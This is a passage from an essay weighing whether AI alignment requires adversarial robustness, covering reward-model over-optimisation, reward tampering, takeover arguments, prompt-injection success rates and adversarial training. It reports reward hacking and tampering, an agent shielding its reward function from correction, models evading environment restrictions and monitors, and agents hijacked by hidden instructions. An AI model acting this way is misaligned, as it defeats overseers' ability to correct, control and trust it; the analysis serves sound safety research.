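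Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary learning from human feedback. At worst, he thought, training would move from one exploit to the next without settling, which would be useless but probably not very dangerous. But he was concerned about how much extra data it could take. The number of ratings needed might grow only linearly if the reward model generalised well, but could grow exponentially if people had to correct most of its mistakes one by one. In that case, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people rate the main model directly. He also pointed out that repeated feedback is in effect adversarial training. Researchers had used it deliberately for years, and the resulting models were harder to fool but still vulnerable, so he saw no reason to expect the accidental version to do better.

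The critic replied that human feedback was already a commercial success. Gleave answered that he wouldn't call any model of the time aligned, and that people mostly hear about the tasks on which the method works. He expected trouble when developers want a model to far outperform people at a task. That would take much more training than bringing out an ability the model already has, and collecting new human ratings might be too slow and expensive to keep up with the training. With scalable oversight, people may be unable to judge the work themselves, so they couldn't correct an AI helper that has been fooled.

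They also disagreed about how much harm an exploited reward model does before somebody corrects it. The critic expected a somewhat less useful product and thought the fault would show up early, while models were still weak. Gleave worried that even a short period of rewarding bad behaviour might train some part of the model to work against its developers, and that later corrections might remove that part or only teach it to hide better.

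### Staying close to the starting model

Both suggested that a common safeguard might help. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the main model's answers drift from those of the starting model. This keeps the main model to answers that the reward model can judge fairly well.

When Gao and colleagues tested the penalty, it had no measurable effect on true quality at any given distance from the starting model. It only made the main model stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.1, a well-chosen penalty would hold the model near d = 5 and preserve a quality of 2.5, but it could not raise quality above that. Gao and colleagues cautioned that their finding might depend heavily on their training settings. Gleave pointed out that a penalty for leaving the starting model is little help if the starting model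 is itself misaligned.

Developers can also train the main model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. This method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable and the rejected one less so. The critic thought this should completely remove the worry about ordinary human feedback, because there is no separate reward model to exploit. Gleave suspected that the problem would remain in implicit form, and suggested repeating the experiments of Gao and colleagues to find out.

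*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports experiments of this kind, in which GPT-4 judged quality. The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, and correcting for the length of answers did not eliminate the over-optimisation. Gleave was right to suspect that a limited set of comparisons can mislead the main model directly, without a reward model in between.

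### What repeated feedback costs

The rest of the disagreement is largely about how the need for ratings grows. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula for reinforcement learning implies if developers cover a distance d in k equal steps, training a new reward model before each one. Each step adds (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)), so the total is

quality = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k).

With a = 1 and b = 0.4, going to d = 10 in a single step gives a quality of about 0.8, while five steps of length 2 give about 7.2. Ten steps of length 2 reach d = 20 and give about 14.5, so doubling the feedback doubles the improvement. The critic's argument depends on this linear growth. But the calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from one round to the next and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues had not tested these assumptions.

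*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran the process for four rounds with small models, again using a larger reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, as the critic would expect, and training each new reward model on comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. But for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and every method still left a little over-optimisation after four.

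Wolf and colleagues also found that main models often failed to recover from early over-optimisation when training continued from an earlier round. Restarting from the original model in each round was reliable, but it limited what training could achieve. The failures to recover give some support to Gleave's worry that later feedback won't undo the damage, although a model that stays bad at its task has not necessarily learned to hide anything.

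Evidence for exponential growth comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their mathematical model, the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and developers have M comparisons between pairs of answers. If p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average improvement can be no more than

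σ × √(2 × log(1 + 2pM)).

Even if every answer is relevant, so that p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow 5.4σ. Doubling the 3.9σ limit would take about 8 trillion comparisons. A second limit, σ × √(2K), applies to any model whose divergence from the starting model is at most K. Developers should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because they risk over-optimising if it grows faster.

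Aouad and colleagues then trained real reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best quality they could reach rose roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, as predicted. A curve in log M fitted almost as well. On either curve, each further gain in quality requires multiplying the data.

That supports Gleave's case for robustness less than it seems to. The limit holds for any way of learning from the comparisons, including a perfectly robust reward model, because M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers and each answer's quality is modelled as independent of the rest. Better robustness could bring developers closer to the limit but could not raise it. The comparisons are also chosen in advance, without any information about which answers are good. This setup excludes the critic's remedy of collecting new ratings on the kinds of answers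 the main model has moved towards, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore most strongly supports Gleave's premise that helpers are easy to fool. It gives some support to the premise that training will find their flaws, and less to the conclusion that developers must make a reward model robust before they can use it. The critic seems mostly right where people can recognise a bad answer, since repeated feedback reduces over-optimisation even with fragile reward models. We don't yet know whether it can do this for much more capable systems without taking too many resources.

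The critic's claim that a fooled reward model does little harm is harder to assess. If the AISI researchers' suspicion about Mythos 5's training is right, a flawed training signal contributed to attacks on real people, which is much worse than a less useful product. But the researchers did not know whether a helper model was involved.

The experiments on repeated feedback also favour the critic, because the large reward model standing in for people is given each answer in full and its verdict is correct by definition. A manager who reads an incomplete log, however, can approve the same hidden failure in every round, and each new reward model will learn to approve it too. The helper's robustness matters most when the work is too complex for anyone to check, because developers then have to rely on its judgement.

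## Reward tampering treated as a robustness problem

The judge of an agent's behaviour is a program running on a machine, and an agent with access to that machine may not need to fool the judge, because it can change the score directly. Researchers call this reward tampering. They also call it wireheading, after experiments in which rats could stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains and forgot to eat. *The Hammer and the Nuke* uses reward tampering to formally link robustness and alignment, separately from its argument about perception and interpretability.

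### The tampering term

The usual model of an agent treats the reward as a mathematical function outside the world, which no action can change. In practice a program computes the reward and hardware stores it, so both are part of the world the agent acts in. *The Hammer and the Nuke* therefore divides the state s into two parts, the state of the task, s_env, and the physical state of the reward machinery, s_phys. The reward the agent observes is then

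R̃(s, a) = R(s_env, a) + ν(s, a),

where R is the intended reward and ν is the tampering term. While the machinery is intact, ν is zero. Once somebody has interfered with it, ν can be anything.

Suppose the office assistant earns 1 point for each invoice it processes, and its score comes from a file that it can edit. If it edits the file to give itself 100 points at every step and then stops working, R is 0 and ν is 100. An agent that maximises observed reward has no reason to prefer points from R to points from ν.

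Research on robustness uses the same sum. There, an outside adversary picks ν from a permitted set N to hurt the agent, and the agent looks for the policy π that does best in the worst case:

max over π, min over ν in N, of the expected total of R + ν.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) showed that some common training methods implicitly solve a problem of this kind. Penalising an agent for straying from a reference policy has the same effect as preparing it for an adversary who can alter its rewards within limits.

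In the essay, two changes turn this problem into tampering. The minimum over ν becomes a maximum, because the agent tries to make the tampering term as large as possible. The permitted set also becomes dependent on the policy, because the agent's actions determine what it can do to the machinery. This agent can therefore create a fault, unlike the house robot in the shower, which found an existing one.

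### Preparing for the worst case

The essay concludes that worst-case robustness does not ensure alignment. A policy that does well against the most harmful ν is guaranteed a minimum reward, but it may still seek out a favourable ν.

The office assistant shows why. At each step it can process an invoice for 1 point or edit the file. The first edit earns nothing, but every later observed reward is 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two simplest policies are worth

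always work: 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10,

always tamper: 0 + 0.9 × 100/(1 − 0.9) = 900.

If an adversary can subtract up to 5 points from every reward, then in the worst case working is worth −40 and tampering is worth 850. An agent trained for the worst case will therefore tamper too.

However, this depends on what the adversary may choose. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, studied an agent that considers models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold. It picks the policy with the best worst case among those models. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that editing the file will bring 100 points a step, but thinks there is an 8% chance that it will bring nothing ever again. If the threshold is 80%, the assistant considers only the first model and tampers. At 95%, it considers both, so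 tampering has a worst case of 0 and the assistant keeps working for 10.

Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent of this kind will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. It can hand decisions to a mentor, who might cause the event instead. The designers don't have to list the dangerous events, so they would not have to define tampering. But the ideal agent needs far too much computation to build, and nobody has shown that practical approximations keep the guarantee.

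Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, let the adversary choose the true reward instead. It can be any function whose correlation with the stated reward is r over the behaviour of some reference policy. If the reference policy never edits the file, the correlation places no limit on how bad editing might truly be, and the adversary can make it arbitrarily bad. For policies that do only things the reference policy sometimes does, they proved that

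true improvement ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

P is the improvement in the stated reward, and χ² measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. Both improvements are in standard deviations. With r = 0.8, P = 1 and χ² = 2, the agent is sure to improve by at least 0.2. If P doubles but χ² rises to 20, the bound falls to −0.8 and no longer rules out harm. So the essay is right about adversaries who can only add or subtract a limited reward, but its conclusion is too broad for worst-case robustness in general.

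### Acting the same whatever the channel shows

The essay argues that a different property, invariance, does carry over. A policy is tampering-invariant if

π(· | s_env, s_phys) = π(· | s_env, s_phys′)

whenever s_phys and s_phys′ differ only in the reward channel, meaning the part of the machinery that produces and carries the reward. The agent acts the same whatever state the channel is in. According to the essay, tampering therefore cannot change what the agent does, so it has no value to the agent, which has no incentive to tamper.

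The essay therefore counts robustness methods as progress on alignment if they can certify that a policy's actions stay the same. It excludes adversarial training because that prepares an agent only for an adversary who wants to lower its reward.

The assistant that always tampers shows that invariance is not sufficient to prevent tampering. It edits the file at every step without ever reading it, so it acts the same whatever the file contains and therefore meets the definition of invariance.

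In this example, requiring invariance even makes the outcome worse. An assistant that edited the file once and then went back to work would also observe a total of 900, and its work would be worth 9 to the firm. But unless it can keep track some other way, it must look at the file to know it has already made the edit, so it isn't invariant. The invariant assistant keeps editing forever and does no work.

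The argument wrongly infers that tampering has no value to the agent because it does not change what the agent does. The assistant values tampering because it earns points. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) separates the two ideas. An agent has a response incentive for a variable if every optimal policy's decisions depend on that variable. It has an instrumental control incentive if its decisions can raise its reward by changing the variable. An invariant agent does not respond to the channel but can still gain by controlling it. For example, a system that recommends posts could gain clicks by making its users angrier without ever measuring their mood.

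*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves a more general version of the counterexample. If an agent always has an action that produces the highest possible observed reward, and honest work always produces less on average, an optimal agent will take that action every time. The proof uses a policy that takes the action in every state, so the policy is invariant.

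They also trained two small language models that graded their own answers. When the grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. With an external reward, quality was about 0.20. In a third version, the model still graded itself, but the grade did not affect its reward. The average gap between grade and quality on summaries was then about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. The model saw the same prompts in both self-grading versions, so the smaller gap came from cutting the link between its grade and its reward.

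A developer can also easily achieve complete invariance by not showing the agent its reward. Many training systems already send the reward only to the training algorithm, and models can still learn to exploit it.

Invariance also isn't clearly necessary. Suppose an assistant processes invoices while the file is intact and tells an engineer when the file has been altered. Its behavior depends on the state of the channel, so it is not invariant, but the firm would want it to behave this way. The essay partly concedes this when it says that invariance to the whole physical state would rule out legitimate self-monitoring.

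### Judging the future by the present reward function

In an approach that the essay cites as a predecessor, the agent evaluates possible futures using its current reward function, even if its actions would change that function later. According to the essay, this makes the agent's evaluation, rather than its policy, invariant to tampering. That difference removes the incentive to tamper in the counterexample. By the assistant's current standard of 1 point per invoice, always working is worth 10, editing the file once and then working is worth 9, and always editing is worth 0, so the assistant works.

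*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses this approach with a small grid world. The designers want an agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes them. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares. The table shows what the best policy does for three kinds of agent.

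| How the agent evaluates the future | What it does about its reward function | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| By the rewards it will observe | Changes it to reward both objects | Rocks and diamonds |
| By its present function, allowing for how later changes would alter its behaviour | Avoids the user and the squares | Rocks |
| By its present function, ignoring such changes | Neither avoids the user nor steps on the squares | Diamonds |

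The second agent doesn't corrupt its reward function, but it protects a mistaken one from correction. The third agent accepts the correction and acts on it, so its behaviour depends on its reward function and it is not invariant. It still has no incentive to influence the function if the function scores only the state of the world and does not directly affect it. The second condition could fail if other agents could read the function, because the third agent might then change the function to persuade them that it will co-operate.

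An agent that evaluates its plans with its present reward function may still falsify the function's inputs. If the assistant's points depend on a log of processed invoices, it can predict that forged entries will earn points even under its present function. Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the agent's beliefs instead, since an assistant that forged the entries would know that it had not processed the invoices. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent may look for beliefs that the function misinterprets, so the function also needs to be robust.

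### The limits the essay admits

The essay acknowledges that even an agent that never tampers will pursue R, the goal its designers wrote down, which may differ from what they want. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) found such a gap in text versions of several simple safety tests. Language models earned high observed rewards while doing worse on a hidden safety objective, and further training on the observed reward widened the gap.

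It also admits that nobody knows how to specify which physical states make up the reward channel. For the office assistant, the channel might be the file, the software that writes to it, or the manager whose ratings the software records. If the channel includes the manager, an invariant assistant would have to ignore the manager's complaints. The agent may not be able to find the channel's boundary either. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) points out that an agent may conclude that the sending of the reward pleased its designers, and that no observation can refute this conclusion.

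Two further limits concern more capable agents. The model does not cover an agent that rewrites its own policy or builds a successor with different goals. And because the agent helps determine which tampering terms are possible, methods that work against an outside adversary may not scale to this problem.

### What the argument establishes about necessity

Subject to these limits, the essay claims that research on invariance is "a necessary contribution toward alignment in the limit". To support this, it would have to show that an agent without invariance cannot be aligned, or at least that nothing else prevents tampering. It argues only that invariance is enough to remove the incentive to tamper, and the counterexample shows that this is false.

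Other methods can also remove the incentive to tamper. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent to look only a short way ahead and adds an overseer's estimate of how useful each action will be later. In one of its test environments, an agent can block a camera and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) calls this environment a clean analogue of sensor tampering. The office assistant would gain from tampering at any discount factor above 0.01, but an assistant trained only on its next reward would lose a point by editing the file. It would leave the file alone unless the overseer approved of the edit, so the method relies on the overseer's judgement rather than invariance.

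The formal argument shows that an agent can be robust to people who lower its reward and still tamper to raise it. It also suggests a more modest requirement, which is that if an agent is good at maximising observed reward, its designers must make sure that it can't tamper or that it gains nothing by tampering. The way the agent's behaviour is scored has to be robust against the agent's own actions. A more accurate picture of the world would not help, because the tampering assistant knows exactly what it is doing.

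The scoring need not be perfectly secure. If editing the file could raise later rewards only to c instead of 100, always tampering would earn 9c, so working would be better if c were below about 1.11. A penalty of more than 890 points for the first edit would also make working better. These thresholds assume that training finds the best policy, which it may not. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with a capped reward signal learned to satisfy the signal without solving their task, although solving it would have earned more in every setting checked. A modest penalty for resetting the signal made them work on the task again.

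## How much robustness alignment needs, and how much there is

Robustness, including robustness to tampering, can be good enough without being perfect. Nobody can assess the claim that alignment needs robustness until its defenders say how much it needs.

The strictest standard requires that a system have no adversarial examples. The office assistant would never pay a forged invoice, however skilful the forger. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* sets a lower bar and counts robustness as solved if nobody can, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Under this standard, attackers could always be able to trick a system into giving them 10% more in a trade. They could even take over most of a system's resources temporarily, provided that they did no permanent harm and eventually ran out of exploits. The most relaxed standard requires only that a system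 behave adequately on the inputs it will actually receive. An assistant that any competent forger could fool would meet this standard if its invoices came through a channel that no forger could reach.

### Whether perfect robustness is possible

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2025) argues that nothing can meet the strictest standard. The argument extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev considers a policy that blocks unacceptable prompts and a program that checks proofs about those prompts. The main theorem is that some true statement about those prompts has no proof the program will accept. Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy.

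The conclusion doesn't follow, because the unprovable truth in the proof is about program length, not harm. It has the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Suppose a reliable checker could verify this for some prompt when n is a million. A short program could then search all prompts and proofs and print the first prompt with a valid proof. That program would be much shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the verified statement. So the checker can never verify such a statement for large n, although infinitely many of them are true. A filter only has to determine whether to block a prompt, which doesn't require proving how long a program must be to print it.

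Suppose a firm's policy is to block every prompt that contains the word "explosive". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, yet a one-line program blocks all of them. Vassilev also makes a better, informal argument. Because language is so ambiguous, people will probably always find ways to disguise harmful requests and get them past a finite set of rules. This is plausible and fits experience, but it isn't a theorem. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding attacks, and recommends that defenders keep looking for new attacks and updating their rules.

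An older result comes closer to supporting the argument. No program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether that program will ever do a particular harmful thing. An assistant that has to judge any program it receives will therefore make mistakes. It can still avoid running harmful programs by also refusing some harmless ones, or in the extreme case by refusing everything. So an assistant can be perfectly safe, but not while also being perfectly useful.

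The strictest version of the claim that alignment requires robustness is that a single adversarial example prevents a system from being aligned. If no useful system can be perfectly robust, this version is too strong, because it implies that no useful system can be aligned. Putting robustness first would then be pointless, since researchers would never finish it.

### Enough for the inputs that arrive

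In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends something like the most relaxed standard. He is replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods give AI systems a tangle of strange motives. They argue that a superintelligent system would take over and optimise the world for those motives, leaving nothing that people value.

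Carlsmith thinks AI systems may well have alien motives. He also accepts that if people let a system optimise the far future without correction, its values must be almost exactly right, because extreme optimisation magnifies small errors. But he thinks developers should instead aim for a system that follows instructions safely, without resisting shutdown or seizing power, and he expects this goal to tolerate much more error.

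Carlsmith compares two tasks. One is to find all the pictures of cats in a collection and choose one. The other is to find all the options that fit a common-sense reading of some instructions and choose one. Adversarial examples suggest that image classifiers don't recognise cats the way people do, but classifiers can still be reliable on photographs unlike the ones they learned from. He sees no obvious reason why the second task should be very different, provided the training data are accurate and the system isn't deliberately misleading its developers.

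Producing the most cat-like picture possible is a harder test than recognising a cat in an unusual photograph, because a search for the highest score can exploit any flaw in the system's concept of a cat, just as training can exploit flaws in a reward model. Carlsmith thinks that trusting an AI to optimise the future is like asking it for the most cat-like picture, whereas trusting it to turn down a chance to seize power is more like asking it to recognise a cat. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action possible.

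Carlsmith also imagines an AI whose motive is "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The difference needn't be dangerous, since two honest people may disagree about strange hypothetical cases and still both refuse to lie when it matters. Likewise, the AI is safe if, whenever it has a real chance to seize power, it either follows its instructions or fails in a way that isn't catastrophic.

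This argument is about motives, and adversarial examples serve mainly as an analogy. The analogy supports tolerating accidents more than tolerating attacks, since nobody chose the unusual photographs to fool the classifier. Unless developers can keep attackers out, the inputs a system actually receives will include ones that attackers choose, and the relaxed standard becomes nearly as demanding as FAR.AI's.

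### When something searches for the failures

Suppose AI systems take 100 million actions a day, and one in a million goes seriously wrong at random. That makes 100 failures a day, scattered across different users and tasks. Refunds, insurance and second checks might be enough to handle them.

Now suppose attackers control one input in a thousand, or 100,000 a day. Even if they try inputs at random, they will find one that causes a failure about every ten days. They can then send the same input again. If it works every time, they can cause 100,000 failures the next day, a thousand times as many as would occur by chance, and they can aim them where they do the most damage. If developers notice and fix the flaw within an hour, the attackers will cause only about 4,200 failures. That might be acceptable for small payments, but a quick fix doesn't help if the first failure is a catastrophe.

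The search can also come from the system itself. Carlsmith calls this worry the "nearest unblocked neighbor". A system that is forbidden the obvious harmful ways of reaching its goal may find another harmful way that isn't forbidden. Suppose it fails to recognize one harmful plan in a million as forbidden, independently for each plan. The chance that it misses at least one is 0.002% if it considers 20 harmful plans and 63% if it considers a million. If the harmful plans achieve the goal better than the legitimate ones, the system will choose a harmful plan it missed.

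Carlsmith agrees that this is a real problem, especially for a system with very many ways to take over. He therefore wants developers to limit what a system can do as well as what goals it has. He is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which are easier to restrict.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training, because its intelligence would give it more options. Carlsmith considers this plausible but avoidable. Developers might increase a system's ability only while it has no opportunity to do harm, test it thoroughly at the new level, and keep training it on the kinds of task it performs. But developers would have to be able to tell when a system has no such opportunity. In the 2026 incidents involving Anthropic's models, staff wrongly thought they had cut the tests off from the internet. Carlsmith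 himself calls relying on superintelligent systems with alien motives extremely dangerous, and hopes earlier systems will help researchers find an alternative.

### People as a test case

People don't meet the strictest standard either. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, and con artists regularly deceive people. FAR.AI's essay raises the possibility that people have adversarial examples much as neural networks do, but that theirs are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and brains are hard to inspect.

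Animals provide some evidence for this. In 2022, Chong Guo and colleagues reported that neurons in monkeys' visual systems were about as easy to disrupt with small changes to an image as those in adversarially trained networks. Monkeys see well enough to live in the wild, so a visual system can apparently work well even if its individual neurons are easily disrupted. But the finding is about neurons, and doesn't show how often such changes would make a monkey mistake one object for another.

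We let people fly aircraft and manage other people's money even though they can be fooled, so a system can be trusted without being impossible to fool. But this trust depends on safeguards as well as on how hard people are to deceive. For example, banks require two signatures for large transfers, and courts can reverse a fraudulent sale.

It also helps that attacking people is slow. A forger can't try 10,000 versions of an invoice on the same accountant, who would soon become suspicious. Accountants also differ from one another. If a forged invoice fools one accountant in a thousand, a forger who sends it to a million firms will fool about 1,000 of them, and some of the others will report it. If all the firms use copies of the same AI assistant, the forger can privately test invoices on one copy until one works, and that invoice will probably fool most of the others. The developer can correct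 every copy at once, which nobody can do for accountants, but only after discovering the attack.

The comparison with people therefore counts against the strictest standard, but it doesn't show that an AI system is safe enough if it is no easier to fool than a person. A system with a million identical copies may need to be much more robust than any person it replaces.

### Superhuman ability without robustness

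In 2022, researchers including some at FAR.AI attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. As *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes, they trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. The attack also worked on two other strong Go programs.

The result was surprising because Go should favour robustness. A Go program's sole aim is to beat its opponent, while in most applications resisting an opponent is one aim among many. KataGo also searches through possible moves before it plays, which can correct errors in its initial evaluation. More search made it harder to beat, but the researchers could still exploit it when it examined up to 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level.

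In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three ways to defend a Go program: training it on positions from known attacks, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

The Go program KataGo shows that superhuman ability at a task does not guarantee robustness at the same task. It is weaker evidence about language models, which, unlike a Go program, can use general knowledge to recognise a trick and can ask a supervisor before taking a suspicious action.

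### How often hidden instructions succeed

The most closely studied attack on AI agents is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an agent reads, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. An agent usually can't refuse to read such material, because it needs the rest of it to do its job.

Developers' own tests show large improvements during 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers two less capable models. A Chinese-language news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives its figures for resistance to indirect injection as 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, the version for free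 users.

A low failure rate per attempt can still add up. If an attack succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The last two columns of the table apply this formula to OpenAI's rates.

| Model | Indirect injections resisted | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
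| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.23% | 32% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.80% | 35% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.13% | 25% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% | 2% | 19% |

Real attempts are not independent, as older tests by Anthropic show. According to a summary by SuperAlign, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 when it was operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. But attackers with 200 attempts succeeded in only 78.6% of cases, presumably because some situations are much harder to exploit than others. This variation probably makes the last column of the table too high. However, an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula implies.

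Extra safeguards lowered the figure for 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding task, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, with or without safeguards. Its robustness evidently depended on its task as well as its training.

The programmer Simon Willison describes a public challenge in which people emailed an agent based on the same model and tried to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true success rate as high as about one in 2,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, the organisers would have needed about three million attempts without a success, and even then the result would apply only to attacks like the ones people had tried. Willison thinks developers' efforts have made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against using an agent where a successful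 attack could do irreversible damage.

Measured robustness also depends on the attacker. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, found a successful attack on the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A model that resists human attackers may still do badly against an automated one. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist attacks, so the models' high scores on OpenAI's own injection tests may not fully carry over to other kinds of attackers.

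### Whether bigger models and longer reasoning help

More capable models in the same family seem to be more robust. GPT-6 Astra resisted more indirect injections than GPT-6 Sol, which resisted more than GPT-6 Luna. But GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol from the previous generation, so newer models aren't always more robust. OpenAI also cautions that scores published at different times may not be directly comparable, and it attributes much of Astra's results to special training against attacks, so we can't tell from these figures how much capability alone improves robustness.

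The KataGo results suggest that longer reasoning reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it. In the October tests of language models, 鲍 reports, GPT-6 Sol at the highest level of reasoning got around restrictions in its environment, despite warnings, 28% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found these results hard to interpret, partly because the models sometimes mistook an obstacle in the test for a prompt injection. A model that has learned to distrust instructions in what it reads may also ignore a genuine warning, so developers who want an agent to reject every false instruction need to consider how many legitimate ones it will also reject.

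A model can become more robust to outsiders while becoming harder to oversee. Astra's robustness improved, but OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when told to.

### Training on more attacks

Adversarial training for agents starts from a collection of successful attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) found in *PIPETTE* that a larger collection can produce a weaker defence. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

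They then trained one copy of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning, and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. The most effective attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the other copy in 27.5%. The larger collection also gave the worse result in two of three further comparisons, which used a different model or training method.

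Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that those percentages are 19 and 11 tasks out of only 40. A gap that large could arise by chance roughly one time in ten, and in the other comparisons the gap was only one or two tasks. The experiment also didn't compare trained agents with untrained ones. The researchers had chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so training on either collection probably made that model more robust. The result is evidence that the number of attacks is a poor guide to training quality, not that training on attacks makes agents worse.

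He and colleagues suspect that both tools kept rewording a few successful tricks. When the researchers rewarded an attack tool for finding different kinds of attack, and also changed how the agent was trained, persistent attackers hijacked at most 10% of the same tasks. After training, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%.

Standard training often reduces performance on ordinary tasks more. Training a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the two original collections cut the share of ordinary tasks it could complete from 40% to between 15% and 30%, depending on the collection and method. An agent that does less is also harder to hijack, so a low rate of successful attacks is weak evidence of robustness unless the agent can still do its work.

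### The odds of solving it

In a 2023 essay, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. It put the chance of solving it afterwards at 45% and of never solving it at 35%. FAR.AI presents these numbers as subjective. Because the essay sets a low bar for solving robustness, the chance of eliminating adversarial examples altogether must be lower.

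One reason for the pessimism was how much accuracy was lost in making image recognition robust. The best classifiers at the time labelled 91% of ordinary test images correctly. A leading certified method guaranteed correct answers for 77.8% of images against very slight changes. For changes three times as large, though still invisible to people, the figure fell to 54.6%, below the 62% that a well-known classifier had achieved on unaltered images in 2012.

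The essay described two ways researchers could succeed in time, through a sudden insight or through gradual progress as AI systems became more capable. The lower injection rates of 2026 look like gradual progress and are a reason for somewhat more optimism than in 2023. But they measure how often attacks succeed, whereas the low bar concerns how much harm a successful attack can do. An attack that works once in 500 attempts is tolerable if it can only change a lunch order, but not if it can shut down a power grid.

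According to the essay, the situation would be volatile if nobody ever solved robustness. AI systems might constantly exploit each other, hold back for fear of retaliation, or agree to modify themselves so they no longer attack. The essay's 2023 estimate was an 80% chance that transformative AI would arrive before robustness was solved, if it ever was. Anyone who accepts that estimate and believes alignment requires at least the low bar of robustness should expect transformative AI to arrive unaligned unless people delay it.

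## Working on alignment without solving robustness first

FAR.AI is pessimistic about robustness but doesn't think everything else must wait for it. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, it is most hopeful about fault-tolerant alignment, which still works when something fools part of the system. By 2023, machine learning researchers had spent almost a decade on adversarial robustness with modest results, while hardly anyone had worked on fault tolerance. FAR.AI agrees with *The Hammer and the Nuke* that fragile systems endanger alignment, but it would have the next researcher work on fault tolerance rather than robustness.

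### Designing for failure

FAR.AI compares the choice to one in computer security. Programmers can fix a program's flaws, or they can limit what the program can do so that an attacker who finds a flaw gains little.

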